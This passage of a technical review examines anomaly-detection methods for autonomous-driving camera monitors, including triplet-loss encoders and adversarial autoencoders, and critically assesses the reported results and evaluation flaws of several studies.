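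*Distant moments of a drive* can serve as dissimilar images, and choosing them requires only timestamps. *Expert-LaSTS* (Wurst, Balasubramanian et al., 2022) describes an earlier autoencoder for sequences of traffic images, whose triplet loss gives frames that are close in time similar codes. This assumes that a scene changes gradually. A car waiting at a red light records almost identical images a minute apart, and the loss may push their codes apart. When a car enters a tunnel, the loss pulls together the codes of neighbouring frames that look completely different.

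*Altered images* can serve as the similar or the dissimilar example in a triplet. A slightly altered copy of the anchor is a convenient similar example and teaches the encoder to ignore the alteration. The choice of alteration matters because an encoder that learns to ignore artificial fog may also ignore real fog. A heavily altered image, random noise or the output of a generative network can serve as the dissimilar example, or negative. These negatives are substitute anomalies, so the encoder no longer learns from normal images alone.

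### Sorting roads by their layout

*Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space* (Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) aims to find road layouts on which a driving system has not yet been tested. Its images are drawings of roads seen from above, generated from the public map OpenStreetMap. Each image shows an area of 100 by 100 metres at 64 by 64 pixels, with grey roads and white lane markings on a black background.

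For each drawing, the software also built a graph of connected pieces of lane. The graph contained the lanes a car could reach within five seconds at the permitted speed, up to and including the first junction, plus the lanes beside them. Two drawings counted as similar if their graphs were *isomorphic*, meaning the pieces of lane in one can be matched one to one with those in the other so that all the connections agree. Two roundabouts with the same connections therefore count as similar even if one is much larger.

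The program picked an anchor at random, then a drawing with the same graph and one with a different graph. The encoder reduced each drawing to 50 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the anchor. Training minimised the unweighted sum of the triplet and reconstruction losses. For the encoder, the team compared ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, with *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

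The encoders trained on about 70,000 drawings of highways, roundabouts, crossings and other roads. The team then fitted outlier detectors to the codes of highway drawings alone and treated rural and inner-city roads as anomalous. It preferred *angle-based outlier detection*, which looks at the directions from one code to the others. From inside a cloud of codes, the others lie in all directions. From far outside, they all lie in roughly the same direction, so a small variation in angle indicates an outlier. This detector gave the following results:

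| What the detector received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 codes, reconstruction loss only | 0.784 |
| ResNet-18 codes, both losses | 0.956 |
| Small vision transformer codes, both losses | 0.920 |
| Large vision transformer codes, both losses | 0.956 |

The two ResNet-18 rows are the most informative comparison because the network, data and detector were the same. Adding the triplet loss therefore explains the rise from 0.784 to 0.956.

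The comparison with outside methods is much weaker evidence. A convolutional autoencoder scored 0.855 by reconstruction error, and f-AnoGAN, a detector built on a generative network, scored 0.758. Both had trained only on highways. The triplet encoders had trained on every type of road, including the rural and inner-city drawings used as anomalies in the test, and the loss had used the graphs to push different layouts apart. The result shows that layout labels can organise *known* layouts, but not that the encoder would recognise a type of road missing from its training.

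This is reasonable for the team's purpose, because a map already contains the layouts and the team wants to know which of them the driving system has encountered. There is no equivalent map of road hazards. Wurst and colleagues also acknowledge that simple rules applied to the graphs could find unknown layouts directly, though without comparing the shapes of the roads.

The reconstruction loss had a mixed effect on detection. With a small ResNet, adding it raised the AUROC of the angle-based detector from 0.892 to 0.954 but lowered that of a one-class SVM from 0.959 to 0.950. The highest AUROC in the study was therefore 0.959, from codes trained with the triplet loss alone. But the reconstruction loss clearly made drawings with neighbouring codes look more alike, reducing the average pixel distance between a drawing and its five nearest neighbours in the latent space from 25.6 to 16.9.

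These drawings leave out most of what makes camera images difficult, including light, weather, vehicles and obstacles. A developer could use the car's position to find a graph for each camera image, but the graph would be the same with or without lost cargo on the road.

### Unfamiliar traffic signs

Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, used real photographs, though of single traffic signs instead of whole road scenes. They trained on pairs with a *contrastive loss*, a close relative of the triplet loss. For two images whose codes are a distance D apart, the loss is

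½ × D² if they belong to the same class

½ × max(0, m − D)² if they belong to different classes

The basic version, ML (for "metric learning"), trained only on normal classes. The other version, ODM, also trained on anomalous images. It pushed them away from normal images but did not pull them towards one another, since anomalous images may have nothing in common. Only ML therefore meets the condition of training without anomalous examples.

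The team made about half of the sign classes in the Tsinghua dataset normal and compared its method with ODIN, which detects anomalies from a classifier's confidence. The table gives the share of anomalous images that each method missed when it flagged 5% of normal ones. (This is the reversed version of FPR95.)

| Method | Anomalous training images | Unfamiliar signs missed | Background patches missed | Noise images missed |
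|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | None | 8.7% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| ML | None | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ODM | Unfamiliar signs | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| ODM | Background patches | 8.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| ODM | Noise | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0% |

ML detected all three kinds of anomaly better than ODIN without training on any of them. Adding anomalous images to the training data sometimes worsened detection. For example, training with background patches almost eliminated misses on such patches but raised the share of unfamiliar signs missed from 5.2% to 8.7%.

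Training on one kind of anomalous image may not help a model detect other kinds. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ODM was trained with pictures of house numbers as anomalies. It separated house numbers from normal images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but reached only 0.66 and 0.68 on two other sets of photographs. On random noise it scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

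The sign results also depended on how the team divided the classes. In the main test, it kept very similar signs together, so speed-limit signs, for example, were either all normal or all anomalous. It also ran ten random splits without this rule, in which a left-turn sign could be normal and a right-turn sign anomalous. On these splits, ML missed 21.1% of unfamiliar signs on average and ODIN 20.9%, so ML lost its advantage on unfamiliar signs at this threshold. Even ODM, which was trained with unfamiliar signs, missed 16.3%.

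### Drivers' reactions and network traffic

Other studies have built triplets from successive stretches of a recording, but not from images. *Use of Triplet-Loss Function to Improve Driving Anomaly Detection* (Qiu, Misu and Busso, 2020) looked for unusual moments in human driving. The data combined the driver's heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance with vehicle signals such as speed, steering angle and brake pressure. A generator network predicted the next six seconds of these signals from the previous six.

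Each triplet consisted of the real signals for those six seconds as the anchor, the prediction for the same period as the similar example, and a prediction for another, randomly chosen period as the dissimilar example. After training, the anomaly score was the distance between the codes of the real and predicted signals. A high score meant that the driver or the car had done something the generator had not predicted.

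Qiu and colleagues used about 130 hours of city driving, including 12 for testing. They compared the triplet score with an older score that measured how realistic a second network judged the real and predicted signals to be. The 100 highest-scoring segments under each score, and 100 random ones, contained:

| Selection | Possible hazard or traffic violation | Ordinary manoeuvre | No annotated event |
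|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet score | 12 | 67 | 21 |
| Older score | 9 | 60 | 31 |
| Random | 4 | 43 | 53 |

The triplet score found slightly more possible hazards than the older method, but two-thirds of its selections were ordinary manoeuvres such as turns. Three people rated the 40 highest-scoring videos from each method. Of the 120 ratings per method, 22 were "risky" for the triplet score and 20 for the older method. The ratings could not differ much because 27 of the 40 videos were the same. Some of the improvement came from comparing the second network's internal features instead of its final output, which helped even without a triplet loss.

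Qiu and colleagues point out that the method can detect a hazard only if the driver reacts to it. If the driver misses a pedestrian, the signals stay normal. The study used the camera recordings only for annotation and for the ratings, so it does not test whether a triplet loss improves codes for images.

Boone, Seyfi and Afghah (2025), in *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection*, applied the idea to computer network traffic. They wanted to protect connected vehicles from cyberattacks, but their data came from home and industrial devices. Each input was a sequence of 25 traffic records. The similar example was a copy of the anchor with a little noise added, and the triplet negative was another harmless sequence. They used reconstruction error as the anomaly score and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on harmless training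 data.

| Dataset and training | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Home devices, reconstruction loss only | 66.6% | 0.1% |
| Home devices, both losses | 97.3% | 0.9% |
| Industrial devices, reconstruction loss only | 99.99% | 5.0% |
| Industrial devices, both losses | 100% | 0.9% |

On the industrial data, the triplet loss cut false alarms without losing detections. On the home data, it caught many more attacks but also raised more false alarms, so part of the gain may come from a threshold that was less strict in practice. The paper's precision and recall figures are hard to use because it defines recall by the same formula as the TPR but gives 100% for recall where the TPR is 97.3%.

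The results for both losses also come from the best weights found by searching λ₁ and λ₂ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Without attack data, a developer would not know which weights to choose. Averaged over all the weights, the method's TPR on the home data was 95.7% and its FPR was 5.9%, far above the 1% that the threshold was meant to allow.

The same method may be less suitable for camera images. Two sequences of network traffic usually differ in some meaningful way, but two frames of an empty motorway may differ only in the position of the lane markings. Using one frame as the triplet negative for the other would train the encoder to exaggerate a trivial difference.

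### Do tight clusters leave anomalies outside?

The usual argument for these losses is that anomalous images will stand out if normal images form tight clusters. Boone and colleagues measured the average width of the harmless codes as 0.20 with the triplet loss and 0.72 without it, which is surprising because their loss pushes different harmless sequences apart. A narrower cluster is not enough to improve detection, because the training that shrinks it changes the codes of all images, including anomalous ones. Suppose a cluster shrinks from a radius of 0.8 to 0.2. An anomaly that was 0.6 from the centre is now outside the cluster if it stays there, but still inside if training moves it to 0.15.

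Nothing in the loss prevents this, because the loss contains only distances between training images. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers for each image:

code = (layout, k × hazard)

The hazard value is 1 if there is an unfamiliar object on the road and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for every training image. The distances between training images, and therefore the triplet loss, are the same for any value of k. Yet an image of a crossing with a fallen tree lies ten units from the other crossings if k = 10 and exactly among them if k = 0. The reconstruction loss does not determine k either, since no training image contains a hazard to reconstruct. The common penalty on large weights would favour k = 0.

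The similar examples can make the encoder even less sensitive. If two pictures of crossings count as similar although only one contains a parked van, the loss rewards the encoder for ignoring the van. The encoder may then ignore other roadside objects too. This helps it recognise crossings but is a disadvantage in a monitor that should notice obstacles.

The same weakness appears in real images of traffic signs. When Masana and colleagues plotted the codes from ML, the unfamiliar signs lay between the normal clusters. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, they trained ML on 2, 6 and 7. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 21% of the unfamiliar digits 1, 5 and 9 but almost none of the pictures from unrelated datasets. Anomalies that share strokes or shapes with normal classes are the hardest for such an encoder to separate.

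Genç and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained the same network either with a triplet loss or as an ordinary classifier with *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for that task. The triplet version scored each image by the distance to the nearest training code, and the classifier scored it by how uncertain its prediction was. "Near" anomalies resemble the normal classes, and "far" ones differ more. The AUROC figures, averaged over five training runs, were:

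| Normal images | Near: triplet | Near: classifier | Far: triplet | Far: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.923 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 0.744 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.912 |

The triplet loss had a small advantage with ten classes but was clearly worse with 200. It also classified 68% of the normal ImageNet-200 images correctly, compared with 87% for the classifier. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets become harder to form as the number of classes grows.

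The test changed both the loss and the anomaly score, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. The team used separate anomalous validation images to choose between two measures of the classifier's uncertainty, which gave the classifier a slight advantage. All the anomalies were changes in content, so the test did not measure how well a triplet loss works for fog or darkness.

### Using more kinds of similarity

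If an encoder ignores whatever its similarity labels leave out, broader labels are a natural remedy. Wurst and colleagues tried this in 2022 by adding the car's movement to their road drawings. They simulated six seconds of driving for each scene and trained with four examples at a time instead of three. The training pushed the encoder to give the closest codes to scenes with the same layout and route, more distant codes to scenes with the same layout but different routes, and the most distant codes to scenes with different layouts. Among scenes with the same route, the distance also depended on how similar the car's speed and acceleration were.

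The team grouped the scenes by broad category (such as highways or roundabouts), by layout (704 groups) and by combination of layout and route (2,330 groups). It then left one group at a time out of the outlier detector's data and measured how well the detector recognised that group as new. With similarity based on layout alone, the average AUROC was 0.883 for new layouts and 0.847 for new routes. Adding the route and movement raised these to 0.919 and 0.904.

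The choice of triplet negatives also affected which differences the detector could find:

| Scenes used as triplet negatives | New category | New layout | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other layout | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| Only layouts from other categories | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| Only layouts from the same category | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| None (reconstruction loss only) | 0.786 | 0.628 | 0.641 |

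When every triplet negative came from another category, the detector recognised new categories almost perfectly but became worse at finding new layouts and routes. When every negative came from the anchor's own category, it became much worse at recognising new categories. Mixing the two kinds of negatives gave the best overall result. An ordinary classifier trained on the layout and route labels also did well, scoring 0.975, 0.885 and 0.860, so much of the benefit may come from the labels rather than the triplet loss.

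This is good evidence that broader labels help to detect changes in the properties they describe, but much weaker evidence that they help with properties nobody labelled. A developer could add labels for weather, time of day and types of vehicle, but an image of a fallen power line might still match a normal scene on every label.

The test also removed each group only from the outlier detector's data, and the team does not mention retraining the encoder without it. The encoder had therefore probably already learned to separate the "new" layouts from the others. Retraining it without each of the 704 layouts in turn would take a lot of computation, but doing so for a few dozen would show how much of the improvement carries over to layouts the encoder has never seen.

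## Adversarial autoencoders: giving the latent space a known shape

With an *adversarial autoencoder* (AAE), the developer chooses a distribution for the codes of normal images before training starts. Training then pushes the codes to follow this distribution, called the *prior*. The prior is usually the standard normal distribution, in which the numbers in a code are independent and each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A triplet loss influences which normal images lie close together, but their codes can still form a region of any shape, so the developer has to find that region afterwards by fitting a sphere, a density or an outlier detector to the codes.

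*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method as a way to generate images, group them and classify them with few labels. Other researchers later adapted it for anomaly detection. The survey *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes versions that monitor machines and sensor readings over time.

### Two training phases

An AAE has an encoder f, a decoder g and a third network, the discriminator D. The discriminator receives a code and outputs the probability that it came from the prior instead of the encoder. Training on each small batch of normal images has two phases.

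The *reconstruction phase* updates the encoder and decoder, as in an ordinary autoencoder, to minimise

reconstruction loss = average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The *regularisation phase* has two steps. The first draws random codes z from the prior and updates the discriminator to minimise

discriminator loss = −average of log D(z) − average of log(1 − D(f(x)))

The second step leaves the discriminator unchanged and updates the encoder to minimise

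encoder loss = −average of log D(f(x))

*Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018), a comparison of text generators, sets out the objectives in this form.

Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a draw from the prior and 0.2 for the code of a normal image. Its loss on this pair is −log 0.9 − log 0.8 = 0.33, and the encoder's loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. If the encoder's next update moves the code to where the discriminator outputs 0.5, the encoder's loss falls to 0.69. Once the codes follow the prior exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

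The prior constrains only the overall distribution of codes across all normal images, so a single image can have any code.

Training needs random samples from the prior but not its formula, so the developer can choose almost any shape. Makhzani and colleagues also used a spiral and a mixture of ten normal distributions. With labels for 10,000 of 50,000 images of handwritten digits, they assigned each numeral to its own part of the mixture. A developer could try the same with road images, using one cluster for day and another for night.

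### Scoring the code as well as the reconstruction

If normal codes fill a known region, a monitor can measure how rare a new code is. Bouman and Heskes described images that an autoencoder rebuilds accurately although they are far from the normal data. The monitor could catch these images if their codes fall outside the region. The prior also addresses a weakness of Deep SVDD, whose sphere can contain large areas with no normal codes.

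With a two-number code and a standard normal prior, the share of normal codes further than r from the centre is

exp(−r² / 2)

Setting this to 1% gives r = 3.03, so 99% of normal codes lie within that radius. The table applies this threshold to four invented images, along with a reconstruction error threshold of 0.020.

| Image | Code | Distance from centre | Normal codes further out | Reconstruction error | Alarm |
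|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | (0.8, −1.1) | 1.36 | 40% | 0.010 | No |
| Road in fog | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.54 | 0.2% | 0.012 | Yes, from the code |
| Fallen tree | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.36 | 94% | 0.030 | Yes, from the error |
| Lost cargo | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.64 | 81% | 0.011 | No |

The fallen tree's code lies near the centre and looks ordinary, so only the reconstruction error can reveal the tree. The monitor misses the lost cargo because the cargo's code is also common and the decoder reconstructs the cargo well.

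If each threshold flags 1% of normal images, raising an alarm when either measure exceeds its threshold flags between 1% and 2% of them. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the developer could allow 0.5% for each measure, which raises the distance threshold from 3.03 to 3.26. These distance thresholds assume that the codes follow the prior, which a developer can check by counting how many held-out normal images have codes beyond 3.03.

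When codes are long, normal images rarely produce codes near the centre. With 16 numbers, 99% of normal codes lie between 2.27 and 5.85 from the centre, and with 512 numbers, 99% lie between about 20.8 and 24.4. The *density* of the prior is still highest at the centre (with 16 numbers, about 3,000 times higher than at a distance of 4), but the central region is so small that almost no codes fall into it. A monitor that scores codes by density would therefore rate a code at the centre as the most normal, even though such a code is unusual. Flagging distances that are too small as well as too large avoids this error, but it still misses any anomaly whose code lies at a typical distance.

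### Similar names and related methods

A VAE also matches its codes to a prior, but it uses a KL divergence penalty on each image's distribution of codes instead of a discriminator. The AAE compares the combined codes of many images with the prior and can give each image a single code rather than a distribution.

Makhzani and colleagues compared the VAE and the AAE on MNIST digits with two-number codes. The VAE's codes roughly matched a normal distribution but left several small areas empty, while the AAE's codes filled the space. *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range* (2026) cites this result as an advantage of the AAE. Empty areas are a problem for a monitor that measures only a code's distance from the centre, because an anomalous code in one of them would look common. But the comparison relied on plots of the codes and did not test whether either network detects anomalies better.

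*GANomaly* has a similar name and purpose but does not impose a prior on its codes. It borrows from the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator compares them with real ones. GANomaly encodes an image, rebuilds it and then encodes the rebuilt version with a second encoder E:

anomaly score = ‖f(x) − E(g(f(x)))‖

The method assumes that the decoder leaves out anything absent from the training images, so that the two codes of an anomalous image differ.

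The literature does not always keep these methods apart. *GRD-Net* (2026) introduces GANomaly through a passage on adversarial autoencoders. Kratz (2019), in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, applies the term to two other detectors, ALOCC and GPND, although only GPND has a prior. The discriminators compare different things:

| Method | What the discriminator compares | Prior on the codes | Anomaly score |
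|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | Codes and draws from the prior | Yes | Reconstruction error, rarity of the code, or both |
| GPND | Codes and draws from the prior; also real and generated images | Yes | Low estimated probability of the image |
| ALOCC | Real and rebuilt images | No | Low discriminator output for the rebuilt image |
| GANomaly | Real and rebuilt images | No | Distance between two codes |

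"Adversarial" here means that the networks are trained with opposing losses. An adversarial *attack* is a deliberate change to an input that makes a network fail, like the painted lines that misled the simulated car in CARLA. AAE training involves no attack and does not protect the finished monitor from one. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that an attack could defeat the driving network and its monitor at once, and leaves this problem for future research.

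### Results on digits and small objects

*Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021) combines an AAE with conformal p-values. The encoder outputs a predicted class as well as a code, and the decoder uses both to rebuild the image. The AAE generates ten reconstructions of each new image. One detector averages their errors and converts the average into a p-value. Another calculates a p-value for each reconstruction and combines the ten p-values in a martingale.

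The first detector should raise an alarm when p is below ε. The paper's text has this right, but its algorithm box reverses the inequality. With ε = 0.01, a monitor that followed the box would flag about 99% of normal images and let the most unusual ones pass.

Using the average error, the AUROC figures were:

| Normal data | Anomalous data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits in black and white | The same digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.998 |
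| MNIST | SVHN: photographs of house numbers | 1.000 |
| Six MNIST digits | The other four digits | 0.943 |
| Six SVHN digits | The other four digits | 0.840 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four classes | 0.692 |
| Gearbox vibrations under low load | Vibrations under high load | 0.682 |

None of these datasets contains driving scenes. The AAE detected a change in appearance almost perfectly, but unknown classes were harder to detect, especially in CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other methods did better on unknown classes, and point out that their network is shallower and therefore faster. Using the martingale or saliency maps changed the AUROC by less than 0.03.

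Both anomaly scores use reconstruction error, with or without saliency weights, and ignore how rare the code is. The experiment also does not include an ordinary autoencoder for comparison, so it does not test whether giving the codes a known shape improves detection.

The abstract mentions "a small number of false alarms", but the results contain no false-alarm rates. The method also scores each calibration image by the error of one reconstruction, but each new image by the average error of ten. An average varies less than a single error, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies exactly.

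*Beyond the Known* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) uses the latent distribution in its anomaly score. Its method builds on GPND and, like GPND, has two discriminators. One compares codes with samples from a standard normal prior. The other compares real images with images decoded from random codes, which should reduce the blur typical of autoencoders. Training updates the image discriminator, then the decoder, then the code discriminator, and finally the encoder and decoder together.

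The score treats a normal image as a point on a curved surface of images that the decoder can produce, plus some noise. Close to any one point, a flat surface approximates the curved one. The estimated probability of an image then splits into two factors:

p(x) ≈ p(position on the surface) × p(distance from the surface)

The first factor depends on the code's probability under the latent distribution and on how the decoder stretches the space around that code. The second depends on the reconstruction error. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum much like the combined score of Denouden and colleagues.

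One co-author works at Valeo, a supplier of car cameras, but the tests used no driving images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.968. On MNIST, the F1 score was 0.989 when 10% of the test images were anomalous and 0.972 when half were. The paper describes *normal* images as the positive class, so these F1 scores are less impressive than they look. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.947 with 10% anomalies and 0.667 with 50%.

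The results on Coil-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from different angles, are more relevant to roads because they show what happens as the normal data becomes more varied:

| Objects in the normal data | Asad and colleagues | GPND |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.945 |
| 7 | 0.844 | 0.919 |

With seven normal objects, the new method's AUROC fell well below that of GPND, the method it was meant to improve. Road images vary far more than seven objects on a plain background.

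### Simulated and real roads

Kratz tested GPND on road images, along with ALOCC and Deep SVDD, in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. Of the three methods, only Deep SVDD does not use adversarial training. All three used the same basic autoencoder design, with images of 256 by 256 pixels and codes of 512 numbers.

The simulated images came from Pro-SiVIC, where Henriksson and colleagues had used a VAE to separate fog and city streets perfectly from normal images. Kratz trained the detectors on 6,785 images of a sunny highway and again used fog and city streets as anomalies. The real images came from Dr(eye)ve, a collection of five-minute videos from a car's front camera. Here the training set was 6,000 frames of sunny highways and country roads, and the anomalies were rainy drives and sunny city centres. The test set had 600 images of each anomaly type and 600 normal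 images.

| Detector and score | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC, discriminator | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| ALOCC, reconstruction error | 0.330 | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| GPND, estimated probability | 0.955 | 0.021 | 0.427 | 0.385 |
| GPND, reconstruction error | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.514 | 0.486 |
| Deep SVDD, distance from centre | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.781 |
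| Ordinary autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.948 |

ALOCC's discriminator was almost perfect in the simulator but no better than guessing on real roads, where it gave nearly every image the same output. GPND's probability score did slightly worse than guessing there. Deep SVDD and the ordinary autoencoder, the methods without a discriminator, did best on both kinds of real anomaly.

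GPND's 0.021 on simulated city streets means that it rated almost every city image as more normal than the highway images. Reversing the score would give 0.979, as Kratz notes, but it would also turn the 0.955 for fog into 0.045. A developer without anomalous images would not know which direction to choose.

The AUPR figures in the thesis make ALOCC look better on real roads, with 0.748 for rain against 0.5 for guessing. This probably comes from the tied scores. When all images tie, the precision–recall curve has only one real point, where the monitor flags every image and half of its alarms are correct. The area under a straight line from that point to a precision of 1 at zero recall is 0.75.

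The real-road test should have been fairly easy. Kratz took five frames a second from five normal videos and divided them at random, so many test frames had near-copies in the training set. The two adversarial detectors still failed. However, Kratz chose the autoencoder's design by how well ALOCC's version rebuilt 100 training images, and did not search separately for a GPND design. Even in the simulator, GPND's reconstruction error detected anomalies at close to chance level, which suggests that GPND may have trained badly. The thesis concludes that real roads need more complex or better-tuned models.

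GPND had earlier performed well on small images, with AUROCs of 0.932 on MNIST and 0.968 on Coil-100. Its failure on road images is a reason for caution about the newer method of Asad and colleagues, which has the same structure and was tested in similar ways.

A Vanderbilt University group that includes Cai and Koutsoukos has also worked on AAEs for driving. In the slides *Assured Autonomy in Cyber Physical Systems Using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Potteiger, Cai and Koutsoukos show day and night examples and name a driving simulator for evaluation, but give no detection rates. They list real car images and higher-resolution reconstructions as future work. The group's emergency braking results in CARLA came from VAE and Deep SVDD detectors, so they do not show how well an AAE would perform on that task.

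### GANomaly on city traffic

Kratz left out Berkeley DeepDrive, a much more varied collection of road images, after early tests suggested it was too difficult. In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) used that dataset to retest GANomaly. They first roughly reproduced the original results on MNIST. They then treated any road image with a rider, bicycle, motorcycle or train as anomalous and trained on 6,239 images without them. The test set had 902 normal and 957 anomalous images.

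GANomaly rebuilt the road scenes well, including the unfamiliar objects. In one example, a motorcycle in the corner of the picture was reconstructed without distortion. This contradicts the method's assumption, because the two codes are unlikely to differ much if the rebuilt image still contains the anomaly.

Habib and colleagues tried two scores, GANomaly's own and a variant that uses the first encoder for both codes. The paper labels the results inconsistently, so it is unclear which score produced which. One score flagged 3 of the 957 anomalous images and 16 of the 902 normal ones, a TPR of 0.3% and an FPR of 1.8%. The other flagged about half of each group, which is no better than guessing. The score that flagged only 3 anomalous images still had an F1 of 0.64, because the paper again counts normal images as the positive class. The method performed this poorly even though the team used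 98 anomalous test images to help choose the threshold.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.3%, which is misleading because the team rescaled the scores of normal and anomalous images separately, each to a range from 0 to 1. A monitor in a car cannot do this, because it would have to know whether an image is anomalous before scoring it.

Rescaling the two groups' scores separately can create a difference where none exists. Suppose all images in both groups score between 1 and 2, except one normal image that scores 11. A normal image with a score of 1.5 then becomes 0.05, while an anomalous image with the same score becomes 0.5. Habib and colleagues conclude that GANomaly failed to detect the unknown objects, and they do not rely on the 96.3%.

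The test was hard partly because some of the labeled objects were tiny or hidden. In one image labeled "train", no train was visible, and in another the train looked much like a building. The normal images also included pedestrians, who resemble riders. Detecting a distant motorcycle is much harder than detecting fog. Other designs may do better, and Genilotti and colleagues conclude that newer visual anomaly detectors transfer well to synthetic road scenes.

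### The discriminator sees only normal images

An AAE's discriminator trains on samples from the prior and codes of normal images, so its training data includes no codes of anomalous images. If training succeeds, its output is close to 0.5 throughout the region of normal codes, which makes it useless as an anomaly score. Outside that region, few training examples constrain the output.

After training, an AAE monitor can drop the discriminator and score the code's distance from the centre and the reconstruction error. This avoids the discriminator's limitation, but the encoder has the same one. As with a triplet loss, training does not penalise the encoder for ignoring a feature absent from all normal images, so a road with lost cargo can get the same code as an empty road.

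ALOCC instead applies its discriminator to rebuilt images. If the autoencoder distorts anomalies, the discriminator should detect them more easily in the rebuilt images than in the originals. Kratz reports that this raised AUROC from 0.932 to 0.942 on a set of object photographs in the original experiments. The improvement is small, and the nearly constant scores on Dr(eye)ve show that it does not necessarily carry over to road images.

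A third option is to generate examples outside the normal data. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, trained a GAN alongside a classifier of road users. They trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator labels as real but the classifier can't confidently assign to any class. They also trained the classifier to give all classes equal probability for these images. This method doesn't require collected anomalies, but it does require class labels and trains the classifier on generated substitutes for anomalies.

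Nitsch and colleagues used cropped pictures of road users from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, as normal data and general photographs from ImageNet as anomalies. They scored each picture by the classifier's confidence or by *cosine similarity*, which compares the direction of the network's output vector with the average for the predicted class. The table gives AUPR first with anomalous images as the positive class, then with normal images.

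| Training and score | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 0.864 / 0.621 | 0.817 / 0.645 |
| Ordinary, cosine similarity | 0.801 / 0.813 | 0.828 / 0.888 |
| With generated images, confidence | 0.947 / 0.790 | 0.906 / 0.750 |
| With generated images, cosine similarity | 0.903 / 0.899 | 0.879 / 0.915 |

Training with generated images improved every detection metric and changed classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. The car runs only the classifier, so it needs no extra computation. Nitsch and colleagues prefer cosine similarity because it performs best when normal images are the positive class, but when anomalies are the positive class, plain confidence performs better after the same training.

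This result supports training with generated anomalies more than it shows that the classifier can detect anomalies on the road. ImageNet photographs differ from crops of cars and pedestrians in many ways besides the object they show, and some of the ImageNet photographs contain cars. The classifier also examines one object at a time, so another part of the system must first find the object and crop it from the scene.

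### Unstable training

Nitsch and colleagues redesigned an earlier GAN because it trained unstably on driving data. They used fewer convolutional layers with larger filters in the discriminator and randomly switched off units instead of using *batch normalisation*, which rescales values within each batch. They also added a layer to the generator.

Adversarial training is delicate because each network's loss depends on the current state of the other. If the discriminator improves too quickly, the encoder may receive almost no useful signal. Suppose the discriminator easily recognises a normal image's code as the encoder's and outputs 0.01. Under the original GAN objective, the encoder minimises log(1 − D(f(x))), whose gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, has size 0.01. Minimising −log D(f(x)) instead gives a gradient of size 0.99, which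 is 99 times as large. GANomaly uses another remedy, *feature matching*, which trains the generator to make the discriminator's internal features similar for real and rebuilt images.

The losses are also hard to interpret. Perfectly matched codes would produce a discriminator loss of 1.39, or 2 × log 2, but so would a discriminator that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5. A developer can train a new discriminator on the finished codes to tell these cases apart. If it quickly learns to separate held-out normal codes from samples from the prior, the match is poor.

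Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much the scores of normal images vary between runs, but not which run detects anomalies best, because encoders that match the prior equally well can still place the same unfamiliar object in different parts of the latent space.

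## Comparisons on anomalies the monitors never saw

A fair test of a one-class monitor uses anomalies that did not influence any earlier decision. Training only on normal images does not guarantee this, because anomalies can still influence the developer's choice of network architecture, when to stop training and the threshold. Mosin and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on empty roads, but they needed images of vehicles to learn which design reached an AUROC of 0.993.

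Studies also differ in what they count as anomalous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who built the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, say that confusing terminology, inconsistent datasets and erroneous practices make it hard to track progress in the field.

### Choosing a model by its test score

Suppose 20 monitors all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and a team compares them on 100 normal and 100 anomalous images. With so few images, a measured AUROC typically differs from the true value by about 0.03. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured AUROCs would average about 0.86, even though no monitor is better than the others. More test images would reduce this overestimate.

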